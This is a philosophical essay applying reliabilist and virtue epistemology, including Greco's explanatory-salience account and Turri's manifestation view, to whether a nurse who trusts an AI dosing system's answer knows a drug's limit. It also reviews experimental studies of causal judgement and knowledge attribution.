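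Reliabilists have noticed such cases and don't regard them as a threat. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, considers an output that is accurate despite a random fault, such as a number growing too large on one occasion for the memory reserved for it. He calls the faulty process "largely irrelevant" from a reliabilist standpoint, since an accurate output is not an error. This is reasonable if the question is whether to keep using the algorithm, but it doesn't settle whether the person who received that output knows that it is true.

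Durán's own concern is rare but terrible errors. Humphreys had argued that a single such error, such as a face-recognition program placing an innocent person at a crime scene, can be enough to withdraw our trust in an algorithm, however good its overall record. Durán replies that we should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic, but if it was a random failure, we were unlucky and our assessment of the algorithm can stand.

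Running the query again would also help the nurse in the cancelling-errors case, once the momentary fault had passed. But Durán's procedure begins when somebody notices an error. The answer the nurse received was correct, so even a colleague who checked it against the printed reference would have found no reason to rerun the query.

### Which process did the nurse use?

We get the figure of 94.9% by treating the relevant process as "asking this system". We could also describe what the nurse did as "asking this system while it is faulty", which is only 10% reliable. Both descriptions are correct, but her belief is clearly justified under the first and clearly unjustified under the second.

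Only a type of process can have a rate of success, and any particular process belongs to endlessly many types, some more reliable than others. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Conee and Feldman illustrate it with Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain are a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognizing a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Because the window is solid, they are also a case of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable.

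Describing the process more narrowly doesn't always lower its reliability. In the cancelling-errors case, a reliabilist could describe the process as "asking for this drug's limit while the table says 80 mg and the converter halves it". That process gives 40 mg, the correct limit, every time, so it is 100% reliable. By choosing the description, a reliabilist could defend almost any verdict on whether the nurse knows the limit.

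Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution. It must follow a general principle rather than pick types case by case to fit our intuitions. It must give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. And it must reach those verdicts through reliability, without relying on a prior judgment about whether the evidence was good.

Everyday categories don't meet these conditions. A quick glance can justify Smith in believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves, even though she would form both beliefs by a quick glance. Habits don't meet them either, since she may use several at once, or none when she just happens to notice a bird. Scientific categories don't single out one kind of process, because the same event in her brain is electrochemical, perceptual and visual, and all of these are legitimate kinds. Conee and Feldman call the prospects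 for a solution "worse than bleak".

For AI systems, everyday and scientific categories may favor opposite answers. A nurse would naturally say that she looked up the dose on the hospital's system, which suggests the broad description. An engineer investigating the incident would distinguish normal operation from a fault state because different causes produce the answer in each, which suggests the narrow description.

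The most principled choice may be to let the believer's own evidence determine the type of process. Juan Comesaña proposed a solution like this in 2006, in which the relevant process is believing a particular claim on the basis of particular evidence. The nurse's evidence is the figure on the screen and the system's good record, and beliefs based on such evidence are usually true. This solution gives a reason to use the broad description, and it avoids the odd result that she is justified on Monday but not on Tuesday when everything looks the same to her on both days. But she has the same evidence in all five cases, so a reliabilist who accepts this solution must give the same verdict on all five.

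### When nearly everyone is healthy

A source can also be reliable without being sensitive to the facts it reports. Vandenburgh gives the example of a disease that 2% of patients have. A test that always reports "no disease" is right for 98% of patients, a higher rate than the dosing system's, although its result doesn't depend on the patient.

Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, and a test reports it at random in one patient in 1,000. The test is right about 97.9% of the time, but only 2% of its positive reports are true, so a patient who is told that she is ill has almost certainly been misled. This raises the generality problem, because "believing this test" and "believing a positive result from this test" have very different rates of success. Judging the two results separately explains why the positive reports don't yield knowledge, but not why the negative ones don't. About 98% of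 negative reports are true, yet a healthy patient who believes hers learns nothing from it about her own body.

Vandenburgh compares this to a well-known legal example. If the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city, blaming it for every bus crash will usually be correct, but a court would not accept that as proof that one of its buses caused a particular crash. Developers often train AI systems just to maximize accuracy, so a system can score well partly by relying on such background frequencies. If only one drug in fifty had an unusual limit, a dosing system that always gave the standard figure would be right 98% of the time.

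### Reliable processes that are not abilities

Other philosophers attacked reliabilism with cases in which the process is very reliable but the person seems to lack knowledge. Laurence BonJour published the earliest of these in 1980. In it, a man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour held that the belief isn't even justified.

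Lehrer's 1990 case of Mr Truetemp is a more mechanical version. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and gives him the corresponding thought. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he believes it and has never checked. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp has correct information but no grounds for thinking it correct.

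The nurse is in a better position than Truetemp because she knows where her belief comes from and has tested the source. Someone who believed a new AI system from the first day, without knowing anything about it, would be much more like Truetemp. A reliabilist can also try to explain these intuitions away. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by consulting mental lists of processes they regard as reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles processes that most people list as unreliable, which might explain why Norman seems unjustified even when we are told that his power works. This explanation is less convincing for Truetemp, since his device is basically a thermometer.

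Alvin Plantinga's 1993 example is closer to the nurse's situation. He imagined a rare brain lesion that causes the patient to believe that he has a brain lesion. The patient has no symptoms or other evidence, and most of the other beliefs that the lesion causes are absurd. Yet the process that leads to this one belief is perfectly reliable, because nobody can undergo it without having a lesion. Similarly, as long as the two cancelling faults are both present, they always produce the correct figure for this one drug, but they would produce false figures for most others.

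Greco called processes like this "strange and fleeting". They may be reliable, but they are not a stable part of how a person forms beliefs. He later wrote that knowledge has to be grounded in the knower's own abilities and not in a process "that might be engaged in accidentally". This excludes the lesion, which happens to the patient and is not part of his competence. Truetemp is harder to exclude this way because his device is strange but not fleeting. If he had worn it since birth, we might well regard it as one of his senses.

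These cases led many reliabilists to explain knowledge in terms of abilities instead of reliable processes. This change also makes it less arbitrary how we answer the generality problem in the nurse's case, since nobody would count "asking the system while two faults cancel out" as an ability of hers or of the system.

### Plain reliabilism and the five cases

The next table gives the reliability of the process in each of the five cases, under a broad description and a narrower one.

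| Case | Broad description | Narrower description |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | The system's good overall record | For this drug, 0% with the corrupted entry alone and 100% with both faults |
| Lucky sample | The system's good overall record | 20% for this drug |
| Shortcut | 90% | 100% for this drug, whose tablet always suggests 40 mg |
| Hidden helper | 100% while the engineer is at work | Presumably low for the broken system alone |
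| Lucky source | The system's good overall record | Higher still, from the better database |

On the broad descriptions, the nurse's belief is justified in all five cases. Anyone who counts every true belief from a reliable process as knowledge must therefore say that she knows the limit in each case. This seems right for the lucky source and is at least arguable for the hidden helper, but it seems wrong for the lucky sample, where the system had no information about the drug. The narrower descriptions exclude the lucky sample but give no stable answer about the cancelling errors.

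The reliabilist's best reply is to distinguish justification from knowledge. Goldman's 1979 theory was only about justification. A reliabilist can therefore say that the nurse is justified in all five cases, and that whether she also knows depends on some further condition. Vandenburgh's argument about the Covid detector relies on the same distinction.

Reliabilism has a good reply to the charge that it gets Gettier cases wrong. Zagzebski showed that any theory that allows justified beliefs to be false will face such cases, so they are not a special problem for Goldman's theory. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification.

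But even on this reply, being usually right is not enough for a system to give its users knowledge. Goldman himself required more in his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, his account of knowledge required both *global* reliability (success across all or many uses of a process) and *local* reliability (success in situations closely linked to the actual one). The nurse's belief in the cancelling-errors case fails the local requirement, because without the momentary fault she would have believed 80 mg. This requirement is closely related to the safety condition.

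Local reliability doesn't help with the hidden helper case, though. While the engineer is at work, the nurse would get a true answer in every closely related situation and to all her other questions. If she still lacks knowledge, the reason can't be that her source is too unreliable in either sense. It would have to be that the reliability comes from a man she has never heard of rather than from her or the system she trusts.

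## When does an abnormality explain the true answer better than ability does?

The hidden-helper case suggests that it matters where a person's reliability comes from. Greco holds that a person knows something only if she got it right because of her own abilities. But ability is among the causes of true belief in Gettier cases, just as it is in ordinary ones. Lehrer used good eyesight, a reasonable view of his friend's character and a valid inference to conclude that someone in his office owned a Ford, and he would not have formed the belief without those abilities. The nurse would not have believed her screen if she had been unable to tell good sources from bad ones. Greco therefore needed a reason to say that something other than ability is *the* cause in Gettier cases.

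### How people pick out "the" cause

He found one in the work of the moral philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg observed that when we blame a woman for a fire, we imply that she figures importantly in a correct explanation of it. The fire also needed oxygen and something to burn, but an everyday explanation picks out one part of the causal story, here her carelessness, and treats it as the cause. A part that stands out like this has *explanatory salience*.

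Salience depends largely on what is abnormal. We say that sparks caused a fire if sparks are unusual there, but not if the fire broke out in a welding shop, where sparks are common. If a white elephant walks into a room and everyone panics, we call the elephant the cause, although it would have alarmed nobody in a zoo full of animal trainers.

Which cause we cite as the explanation also depends on our interests. A driver who sees smoke coming from the engine wants to know which part to replace, so a mechanic will name the faulty carburetor. When crime fell sharply in New York City, the police credited good policing, the mayor credited broader social policy, and the mayor's opponents credited the national economy. All three could have named a real cause.

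Greco denies that this makes salience merely subjective. Salience depends on what is actually normal and which interests are actually at stake, not on what anyone notices. A visitor who has never heard of lotteries might correctly predict that the next person in line will throw away his slip of paper, but a correct explanation of the visitor's success would still have to mention the lottery. Similarly, two cancelling faults can be the salient cause of the nurse's true belief even if nobody in the hospital ever discovers them.

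### Credit for a catch and credit for a belief

Greco extended Feinberg's account from blame to credit, using two baseball catches as examples. In one, Ken Griffey Jr. runs at full speed towards the wall, leaps, and makes a diving catch. In the other, he trips and falls on his face, and the ball bounces straight up off his head and lands in his glove. Both catches count in the game, but Griffey deserves credit only for the diving catch, because only that one results from his athletic abilities.

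People often disagree about how much ability contributed to a success. Bucky Dent, a weak hitter, hit a home run that put Boston out of the play-offs. Boston fans still call it luck, because the ball would have been an easy out in any other park. New York fans point out that Dent was strong enough to hit it that far and took advantage of the short left field. Greco expects similar disagreements about knowledge. In his example, a gambler insists that he knew his horse would win, and his wife replies that he nearly lost the rent money.

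He then proposes three conditions that are together enough for a person S to know a proposition P:

- *Subjective justification.* S's belief comes from dispositions that S shows when trying to believe the truth. S needn't have any opinion about how the belief arose.
- *Objective justification.* Those dispositions make S reliable in believing P, so they count as intellectual abilities.
- *Credit.* S believes the truth about P because S is reliable. In other words, S's abilities are an important and necessary part of what caused S to believe the truth.

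Later discussions often state the credit condition more strictly. Carter's *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* follows the usual simplification that ability must be the *most* salient part of the explanation.

The nurse has subjective justification in all five cases, since she always does the same sensible thing. If we judge her reliability by her general habit of trusting well-tested sources, she has objective justification too. So we have to distinguish the cases mainly by whether they meet the credit condition.

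### Why ability usually gets the credit

Any true belief has many causes, and it isn't obvious why a person's ability should be the salient one even when all goes well. Greco takes his answer from Ernest Sosa, who pointed out that people depend on sharing information and so need to know who is a dependable source. This shared interest gives ability a *default salience*, meaning that ability will be at least an important part of the explanation unless something else overrides it.

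In some cases of true belief without knowledge, the belief doesn't come from an ability, so there is none for an abnormality to override. Greco imagines Charlie, who has excellent reasons to think that he will catch his connecting flight in Chicago but ignores them and believes it only because he longs to see his fiancée. In other cases, a normally good ability is unreliable in the person's surroundings. Only the remaining cases need an abnormality to explain why the person lacks knowledge. For example, a man with good eyesight mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, which is true because a real sheep is standing somewhere else in it. His eyesight produced the belief, but explaining why he was right requires mentioning the real sheep.

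Greco agrees with Zagzebski that such people have bad luck and then good luck. But he thinks this explains little, because saying that someone is right by luck is close to saying that she is right for some reason other than ability. An appeal to abnormality may be more informative, since we can often tell that an event was unusual before deciding whether the person has knowledge.

### The evidence rule

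A person can deserve credit for a true answer even when it has an abnormal cause. An unlikely coincidence may remind a detective of evidence he has neglected and so allow him to solve the case. An odd noise may make someone turn her head and see something in plain view. Both people still know what they found out.

Greco therefore suggests that a person loses credit when the abnormality is in how she reaches the truth, given her evidence, but not when it is in how she got that evidence. He notes that this resembles Engel's distinction between evidential and veritic luck. He also connects it to moral responsibility, where luck in getting into a situation doesn't cancel credit for what one does there, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for anything.

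He admits the account is incomplete. In a footnote, he considers cases in which the trouble comes from another agent, such as a "helpful demon" who makes sure a person's belief is true. He thinks the demon's interference removes credit even if nothing about it is abnormal, just as it would remove moral credit for a good deed. The footnote gives no general account of which kinds of help remove credit.

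### One sentence on the screen, two different histories

The evidence rule concerns the believer's evidence, and the nurse's evidence is the same in the lucky-source and cancelling-errors cases. The rule therefore can't distinguish the two cases, though it seems suited to the contrast between them. A fault only improves the evidence in the lucky-source case, while in the cancelling-errors case a fault turns a wrong figure into a right one.

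If we describe her evidence as including the exact figure on the screen, she keeps her credit in both cases. All the faults have had their effect by the time the figure appears, so they affect only how she got her evidence. Once the screen shows 40 mg, she can't go wrong by believing it, because the drug's limit doesn't change from one minute to the next. The stopped clock is different because the time does change.

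Suppose instead that her evidence is only that a well-tested system gave her some answer. Then the faults in both cases come between her evidence and the truth, and she loses credit in both, so neither description of her evidence distinguishes the two cases.

To separate the two cases, we have to apply the rule to the whole chain of causes behind the answer. In the lucky-source case, the fault determines which database entry the system receives, and the system reads that entry normally. In the cancelling-errors case, the system receives an entry of 80 mg, and only a malfunction could have produced the true answer from that entry. The earlier judgment that the nurse's luck was veritic also depended on examining the causes behind the answer on the screen.

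This goes beyond Greco's 2004 account, which required the *person* to be reliable. According to the program of UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), he has since considered different models of how people might come to know things from generative AI. These include treating the system as an external instrument, as an artificial agent and as part of a group agent, and he suggested that different models might suit different technologies. On some of these models, part of the credit may belong to the steps inside the machine.

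Even when we consider the whole chain, we need to decide where evidence ends and reasoning begins. In an agent, the language model may receive "40 mg" from the conversion tool and report it faithfully. From the model's position, both faults are part of how it got its evidence, as they were for the nurse. A natural solution is to apply the rule at every step. A fault that only selects the input for a sound step doesn't remove credit, but a fault inside a step does if the output is true only because of it. The chain must also begin with a competent source. If the routing fault had sent the query to a joke website whose author typed in doses at random, the nurse wouldn't know the limit even if the system had read "40 mg" there correctly.

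The next table compares the verdicts we reach by treating the exact figure on the screen as her evidence with those we reach by following the whole chain.

| Case | What is unusual | Judged from the screen | Judged along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | Two faults that offset each other | Credit intact | Credit lost at the conversion step |
| Lucky sample | A correct draw without information | Credit intact | Credit lost to chance |
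| Shortcut | Nothing | Credit intact | Intact if reading tablet sizes is an ability |
| Hidden helper | An unseen engineer's correction | Credit intact | Lost, if Greco's footnote applies |
| Lucky source | A fault that selects a better database | Credit intact | Credit intact |

The lucky-sample verdict comes from chance rather than abnormality, since the software draws every token at random and this draw was entirely normal. Greco's separate principle for lotteries, that salient chance undermines credit, applies here too. Pritchard (2012) gives a similar case in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, in which Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces random answers. Only chance explains why it shows the right answer, 156.

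Chance becomes less salient as a model's information improves. When the right dose has a probability of 93%, the software still draws its answer at random, but we would naturally explain a correct answer by the information that made it so probable. Ability becomes a better explanation than chance somewhere between 20% and 93%, but Greco's account gives no way to determine where.

### What kind of help removes credit

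Greco's footnote about the demon also needs care, because help alone can't explain why credit is removed in the hidden-helper case. Many true sentences reach us because somebody corrected them. For example, the editor of a printed drug reference may have changed 15 mg to 40 mg the day before it went to press, and a nurse who looks up the dose in that book surely knows it.

One difference is that editors are part of how a publisher produces a reliable book, so a person who trusts the book indirectly trusts them, whereas the engineer is not part of the system as the nurse understands it. If the hospital had hired him to check every answer, and staff knew this, it would be natural to say that the service as a whole has the ability to give correct doses.

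It also matters whether the helper changes the answer or the facts. Carter quotes a case of Pritchard's in which Temp reads the temperature off a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Whenever Temp looks, someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Because this helper changes the temperature itself, nobody in the room needs to be good at finding it out beforehand. The engineer has to know the right dose in order to correct the answer, so the nurse has a better claim to knowledge than Temp.

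### Nothing abnormal about a shortcut

In the shortcut case, the system's usual method of going by tablet size was bound to produce the answer it gave. So if only abnormality can override ability as the explanation, ability is not overridden here. Greco can still deny that the nurse knows by saying that going by tablet size is not an ability, despite its good record. But then his objective condition excludes the case, not his account of salience.

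Another response is that whether a method is abnormal depends on what it is compared with. Relying on the tablet's size is normal for this system but would be bizarre for a medical reference. Feinberg counted the unexpected as abnormal, as well as the rare. Everyone at the hospital expects the system to rely on pharmacology, so by that standard the tablet's size is the abnormality that explains the answer.

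But this makes the verdict depend on the comparison we choose. Shope (2008) raises a similar objection in *Abnormality, cognitive virtues, and knowledge*, arguing that Greco's emphasis on statistical abnormality leaves the account open either to a generality problem or to certain Gettier-type cases. The dosing system shows how both could happen. A fault in unit conversion may happen once a year in this system, while software faults of some kind occur in the hospital every day, so how rare the event is depends on how we describe it. If we settle on a single description, we can still imagine a system so badly maintained that such faults are common. A true answer that results from two of them would then be statistically normal, but it would still look like a Gettier case.

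Shope also considers a different sense of "abnormal", in which a factor is abnormal if it makes the causal difference between the actual situation and some contrasting one. The conversion fault is abnormal in this sense because without it the screen would have shown 80 mg. This sense doesn't depend on how often such faults happen. But Shope finds it unclear how the account would then apply to a non-Gettier case about chance, and he doubts that the slogan linking knowledge to a lack of abnormality is much use.

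The lucky-sample case suggests that chance might be hard to cite as an explanation, because there may be no difference in the model between a draw that yields 40 mg and one that yields 20 mg. The lucky-source case does supply a difference to cite. If the usual database lists an outdated limit of 60 mg, the routing fault accounts for the whole difference between a false answer and a true one, yet the nurse still seems to know. Greco needs the evidence rule in addition to any definition of abnormality.

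### When two faults cancel every time

An abnormality can also become normal by happening often enough. In the earlier example, the dose table has doubled entries and the conversion step always halves them. After a year, another correct answer from this system is no longer statistically abnormal, so its abnormality can't override ability as the explanation. On the first day, however, two unrelated mistakes had only just begun to cancel out by coincidence. It would be strange if a nurse who asked that day didn't know the dose limit but a nurse who asked a year later did, since the system worked identically for both.

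We can avoid this result by treating repetition as evidence of an ability, not as what creates one. A system can be disposed to give correct doses before anyone asks it for one, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Whether that disposition counts as an ability depends on whether it is stable and how many questions it covers. Two faults that match for every drug look much more like an ability than two that match for only one. The latter resemble Plantinga's brain lesion, which produces one true belief and many absurd ones.

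Some people will still object that the match is an accident, because nobody matched the converter to the table. They might contrast the system with a short-sighted woman whose optician matched her glasses to her eyes. Her eyes bend light too strongly and her lenses spread it by the right amount, so the two distortions cancel, and nobody doubts that she knows what she sees.

But an ability acquired by accident is still an ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Unger's observation that someone can be very lucky to have the capacities that knowledge requires and still use them to know things. If a bullet narrowly misses the vital regions of her brain, for example, she can still know that she was shot. If this kind of luck doesn't undermine a person's ability, it is hard to see why it should undermine a dosing system's.

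A better reason to hesitate is that the arrangement may not last. An engineer who notices either fault will probably repair it, and every dose will then be wrong by a factor of two. So whether the system has a stable ability depends partly on how closely anyone inspects it. Even this doubt may disappear in a trained system. Training keeps whatever combination of internal settings gives correct outputs, so two distortions could survive *because* they offset each other. Their match would then be no more accidental than the match between the woman's eyes and her lenses, and there would be little reason to call it a fault.

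### Does knowledge follow salience?

Greco later claimed that our intuitions about whether someone knows tend to follow our intuitions about whether her abilities are important in explaining why she is right. Gardiner argues in *Virtue Epistemology and Explanatory Salience* that we can have either intuition without the other.

Martin multiplies 13 by 13 on a calculator. He knows the answer, although almost anyone could have pressed the keys and his abilities hardly stand out. Maud, a brilliant mathematician, works alone for months and correctly solves a hard problem. Her abilities stand out far more than Martin's, but it is less clear that she knows her solution is right until others have checked it. Each colleague who confirms it strengthens her claim to know but makes her own contribution less prominent.

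Gardiner also objects directly to the appeal to abnormality. A team of secret agents has failed for months to crack a code, and a visiting genius cracks it in a day. Alison, a trusted assistant, reads the decoded message. An infiltrator disguised as an electrician reads it over her shoulder from across the room, using superb eyesight and phenomenal reading speed. His abilities are salient because they are unusual, while the genius's abilities overshadow Alison's. Greco's account therefore seems to imply that the infiltrator knows what the message says and Alison doesn't, though they have read the same document.

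Greco's 2004 paper contains an answer to Alison's case. The genius's extraordinary work explains how she came to have the message in front of her, and the evidence rule makes abnormalities of that kind harmless. Once she has the message, she simply reads it. The answer to Maud's case is that salience was never meant to be sufficient. A person must also be reliable, and someone working alone on a very difficult problem may not be reliable enough. Martin's case is harder because it raises the question of whether a user can get credit for what an instrument or an informant does.

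Her objection about interests is harder still. Joe forgets his calculator, borrows one from Kim, and answers a trigonometry question correctly. The salient cause for his teacher, who can influence how well he does mathematics, is his skill, while for Kim it is the loan of the calculator. It would be odd if this difference affected whether Joe knows the answer. Similarly, a software engineer and a head of nursing will look for different causes of the same true answer because they can change different things, but that seems irrelevant to whether the nurse knows the dose.

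Greco can reply that an ability only has to be *an* important part of the explanation, so Kim and the teacher can both recognize Joe's ability as important. He also accepts that whether it is correct to say that someone knows can vary with the context, but on his account this variation comes from differences in practical interest that seem unrelated to the quality of anyone's evidence. Gardiner concludes that a person's abilities must play some part in her getting the truth, but that the size of the part doesn't matter. She keeps Greco's idea that abilities are relative to an environment, so a person needs less skill among helpful experts than among classmates who tell her lies and riddles.

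### Success that manifests ability

If it doesn't matter how much ability contributes, *Manifest Failure* (Turri 2011) suggests that it may matter how ability contributes. Suppose a baby knocks a glass off a table and it breaks. Later, someone knocks over a glass carafe, and Turri catches it because he knows that glass is fragile. Fragility explains both why the first glass broke and why the carafe stayed whole, but only the breaking *manifests* fragility.

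The same contrast applies to success. You put a cup of water in a microwave oven and press start. Normally the microwaves heat the water until it boils. In Turri's second version, the microwaves set fire to a badly insulated wire, the fire disables the part that generates them, and the flames spread and boil the water. The oven started the process but didn't boil the water. As in a Gettier case, good luck cancelled bad luck and produced the expected result. Turri therefore defines knowledge as true belief in which having the truth manifests the person's cognitive competence.

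A belief can be true because the believer was competent and still not be knowledge. Suppose Watson competently examines a misleading crime scene and concludes that the murderer has a limp. Holmes knows who the murderer is and that he doesn't limp. But he sees how competently Watson is working and wants to spare him the disappointment, so he kicks the man hard enough to give him a limp. Watson's belief is now true because he was competent. But he doesn't know that the murderer has a limp, because his skill led to the truth only through Holmes's kick.

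Turri's view handles the nurse's one-off faults well. The cancelling errors resemble the fire, since a second fault intervenes to produce the result a working system would have produced. The lucky-source case is like plugging the oven into a better socket by mistake, since the oven still boils the water itself. His view also explains why some errors are harmless. In another of his examples, Hans brings 100 handouts to a talk, counts 53 people when there are really 52, and concludes that he has enough. He knows this despite the miscount, because his competence easily covers an error of one. Many small slips in a language model's written reasoning may be just as harmless.

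The drawback is that Turri treats "manifests" as a basic notion and doesn't define it. He relies on our ordinary grasp of it, which works for glasses and ovens but is less helpful in the disputed cases. If every oven of a certain make caught fire in this way and always boiled the water, would the boiling manifest a power of the oven? People who disagree about the table with doubled entries will probably disagree about the oven too. His view also doesn't exclude the shortcut. He counts any reliable cognitive disposition as a competence, and the correct dose manifests the system's disposition to go by tablet size.

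Ability may also contribute less to both accounts than it seems to. Nimtz (2012) argues that the word "because" accounts for nearly all of their success, and that other theories of knowledge could get almost the same benefits by adding a suitable clause. A reliabilist might say, for example, that the nurse knows only if she has the truth because the process she used is reliable. If Nimtz is right, virtue theorists lose their special claim to have solved Gettier's problem, but everyone still has to say when an abnormality breaks the connection.

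### Comparing ability with coincidence

Greco eventually gave up the salience account, partly because of objections about testimony. Sven Bernecker argued in 2023 that its central idea could be saved by asking which explanation is better instead of which cause is bigger. On Bernecker's version, a person knows something if and only if, in the circumstances, her abilities explain her having a true belief better than coincidence does.

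Bernecker judges explanations as scientists judge rival hypotheses, by their precision, scope, simplicity and fit with what we already believe. A meteorite impact explains the extinction of the dinosaurs better than poor adaptation does because it also explains the unusual amounts of iridium in rocks from that time. On this view, ability only has to explain the true answer better than coincidence does, so Bernecker doesn't have to say how large a share of the causes ability must be.

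The result depends on what we include in "the circumstances". Bernecker's rule is to include the bad luck and leave out the good luck. He argues that mentioning the good luck would already explain why the belief is true, leaving nothing to ask. In the cancelling-errors case, we include the fact that the table lists 80 mg and ask why the nurse still has a true belief. The system's ability to read its table is a poor explanation, because it would lead us to expect a false belief. A coincidental second fault explains the truth much better, so her belief isn't knowledge.

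His rule works less well in the lucky-source case if the usual database has the wrong limit for this drug. The outdated entry is bad luck, so we include it, and the routing fault is good luck, so we leave it out. Ability then seems unable to explain why the nurse is right, while the routing fault explains it easily. On his rule, she would therefore lack knowledge, even though the system read an excellent source correctly. Bernecker could avoid this by treating the new database as part of her circumstances, just as we treat the slipping mask as part of the bank teller's. He would then need something like Greco's evidence rule to decide which good luck to include.

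The hidden helper case fits the comparison between ability and coincidence least well. Given that the system is broken and produced 15 mg, the best explanation of the nurse's true belief is that an engineer corrects every wrong figure. He does this reliably and on purpose, so it isn't a coincidence, but it doesn't come from the nurse's ability or the system's either. To make the comparison, we first have to decide whose abilities count.

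## Do people's judgements about knowledge follow their judgements about causes?

Greco claims that our intuitions about knowledge tend to follow our intuitions about what explains a true belief. This is partly a claim about psychology. If it is right, people who see an abnormal event as the main cause of someone's true belief should tend to deny that she knows. Researchers have mostly studied the two judgements separately, testing which cause people name and when they say that someone knows.

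### Naming the abnormal factor

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) starts from an earlier experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), people's average agreement that Professor Smith caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

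People may simply have been blaming the professor, so Hitchcock and Knobe wrote two stories with nobody to blame for the outcome. They gave these to 3,422 people, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had philosophy doctorates. In one story, a patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The pharmacist signs properly, the doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. In the other, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do.

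| Statement | All participants | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's decision caused the recovery | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| The pharmacist's decision caused the recovery | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The red wire's contact caused the short circuit | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| The black wire's contact caused the short circuit | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Each person rated one statement per story. If the groups were the same size, the gaps for all participants are about 0.7 standard deviations for the signatures and 1.0 for the wires, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Still, the doctor's rating of 3.9 is just below the midpoint of the scale. On the whole, people didn't quite agree that the doctor caused the recovery, but they disagreed less than they did about the pharmacist.

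The wires are the closest of these examples to the nurse's dosing system, because the norm concerns how a machine should work. This bears on Shope's worry that faults stop being abnormal once they are common. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a version of the pen story in which assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to take them but always did. People still tended to name the professor as the cause. If they judge machines in the same way, they will count a frequent malfunction as abnormal because the machine isn't supposed to work like that. They may also count the tablet-size shortcut as abnormal.

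### When either cause would have been enough

Hitchcock and Knobe think that people pick out causes by imagining how things would have gone if something more normal had happened. Icard and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Suppose that C and A both occur and an effect follows. People imagine C occurring or not occurring, in proportion to how normal each seems. When they imagine it absent, they check whether the effect would have disappeared (necessity). When they imagine it present, they check whether it would have produced the effect even if other things had varied (sufficiency). The strength of C as a cause is then

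P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

where P(C) stands for how normal C is.

If the effect needs both C and A, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A). If P(A) is 0.5, C has a strength of 0.95 when it is abnormal (P(C) = 0.1) and 0.55 when it is normal (P(C) = 0.9). But if either factor alone is enough for the effect, the necessity of C is 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so its strength is P(C). An abnormal factor should then seem *less* of a cause than a normal one.

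To test this, Icard and colleagues recruited 480 Americans for each of two experiments and kept those who passed comprehension checks, 426 in the first and 370 in the second. In one story, Billy and Suzy walk into a room with a motion detector. The versions differed in whether the detector goes off for at least one person or only for two, and in whether Billy is supposed to be there. The second experiment replaced rule-breaking with unlikely events. Participants rated the varied factor from 1 to 7.

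| Structure of the story | Factor normal | Factor abnormal | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, rule broken | 3.37 | 5.61 | 0.27 |
| Either enough, rule broken | 4.18 | 3.25 | 0.05 |
| Both needed, unlikely event | 4.58 | 5.58 | 0.08 |
| Either enough, unlikely event | 4.67 | 3.89 | 0.04 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that abnormality accounts for, setting aside the other factors in the design. By this measure the reversal is fairly small, but it appeared in both experiments. Blame can't easily explain it, because people rated Billy as less of a cause when he had done something wrong.

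Earlier experiments with the motion detector found the effect that the salience account most depends on. When the detector required two people, participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was breaking a rule, although she did the same thing in both versions. When one person was enough, Billy's rule-breaking made no difference to Suzy's rating. An abnormal factor can therefore make a normal one seem less of a cause when both are needed. In Lehrer's office, his good judgment and Havit's Ford were both needed for his belief to be true, so the unexpected Ford should make his judgment seem less important.

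Suppose the nurse's system reads 40 mg correctly while a glitch independently writes 40 mg into the same field. Either one alone would have put the right figure on her screen, so the glitch should only slightly reduce how much we credit the system for it. An abnormality in how an answer was produced shouldn't affect our judgment much unless the true answer depended on it.

The cancelling-errors case fits neither pattern. Once the table is corrupted, the answer is right only because of the conversion fault, but it would also have been right with neither fault. The nearest experiment may be *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, with 1,008 participants, in which an outcome required the actions of two people. Breaking a norm raised one person's causal rating more when the other person also broke one. People may therefore regard each of the two faults in the nurse's case as a strong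 cause, although in that study removing both violations would not have produced the same outcome.

### Which kinds of luck lower attributions

*Knowledge and Luck* (Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw, 2015) reports four experiments on when people attribute knowledge. In the largest, 813 people each read one story about Emma, who buys a stone from a diamond display, puts it in her pocket and leaves the store. They then said whether she knew, as she left, that there was a diamond in her pocket.

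| What happens | Share saying that Emma knows |
|---|---|
| The stone is real and nothing else happens | 90% |
| It is real, and a thief tries to steal it but fails | 83% |
| It is real, a thief takes it, and someone slips a diamond into her pocket | 55% |
| It is real, a thief takes it, but her grandmother once sewed a diamond into the pocket | 39% |
| It is fake, a thief takes it, and someone slips a diamond into her pocket | 38% |
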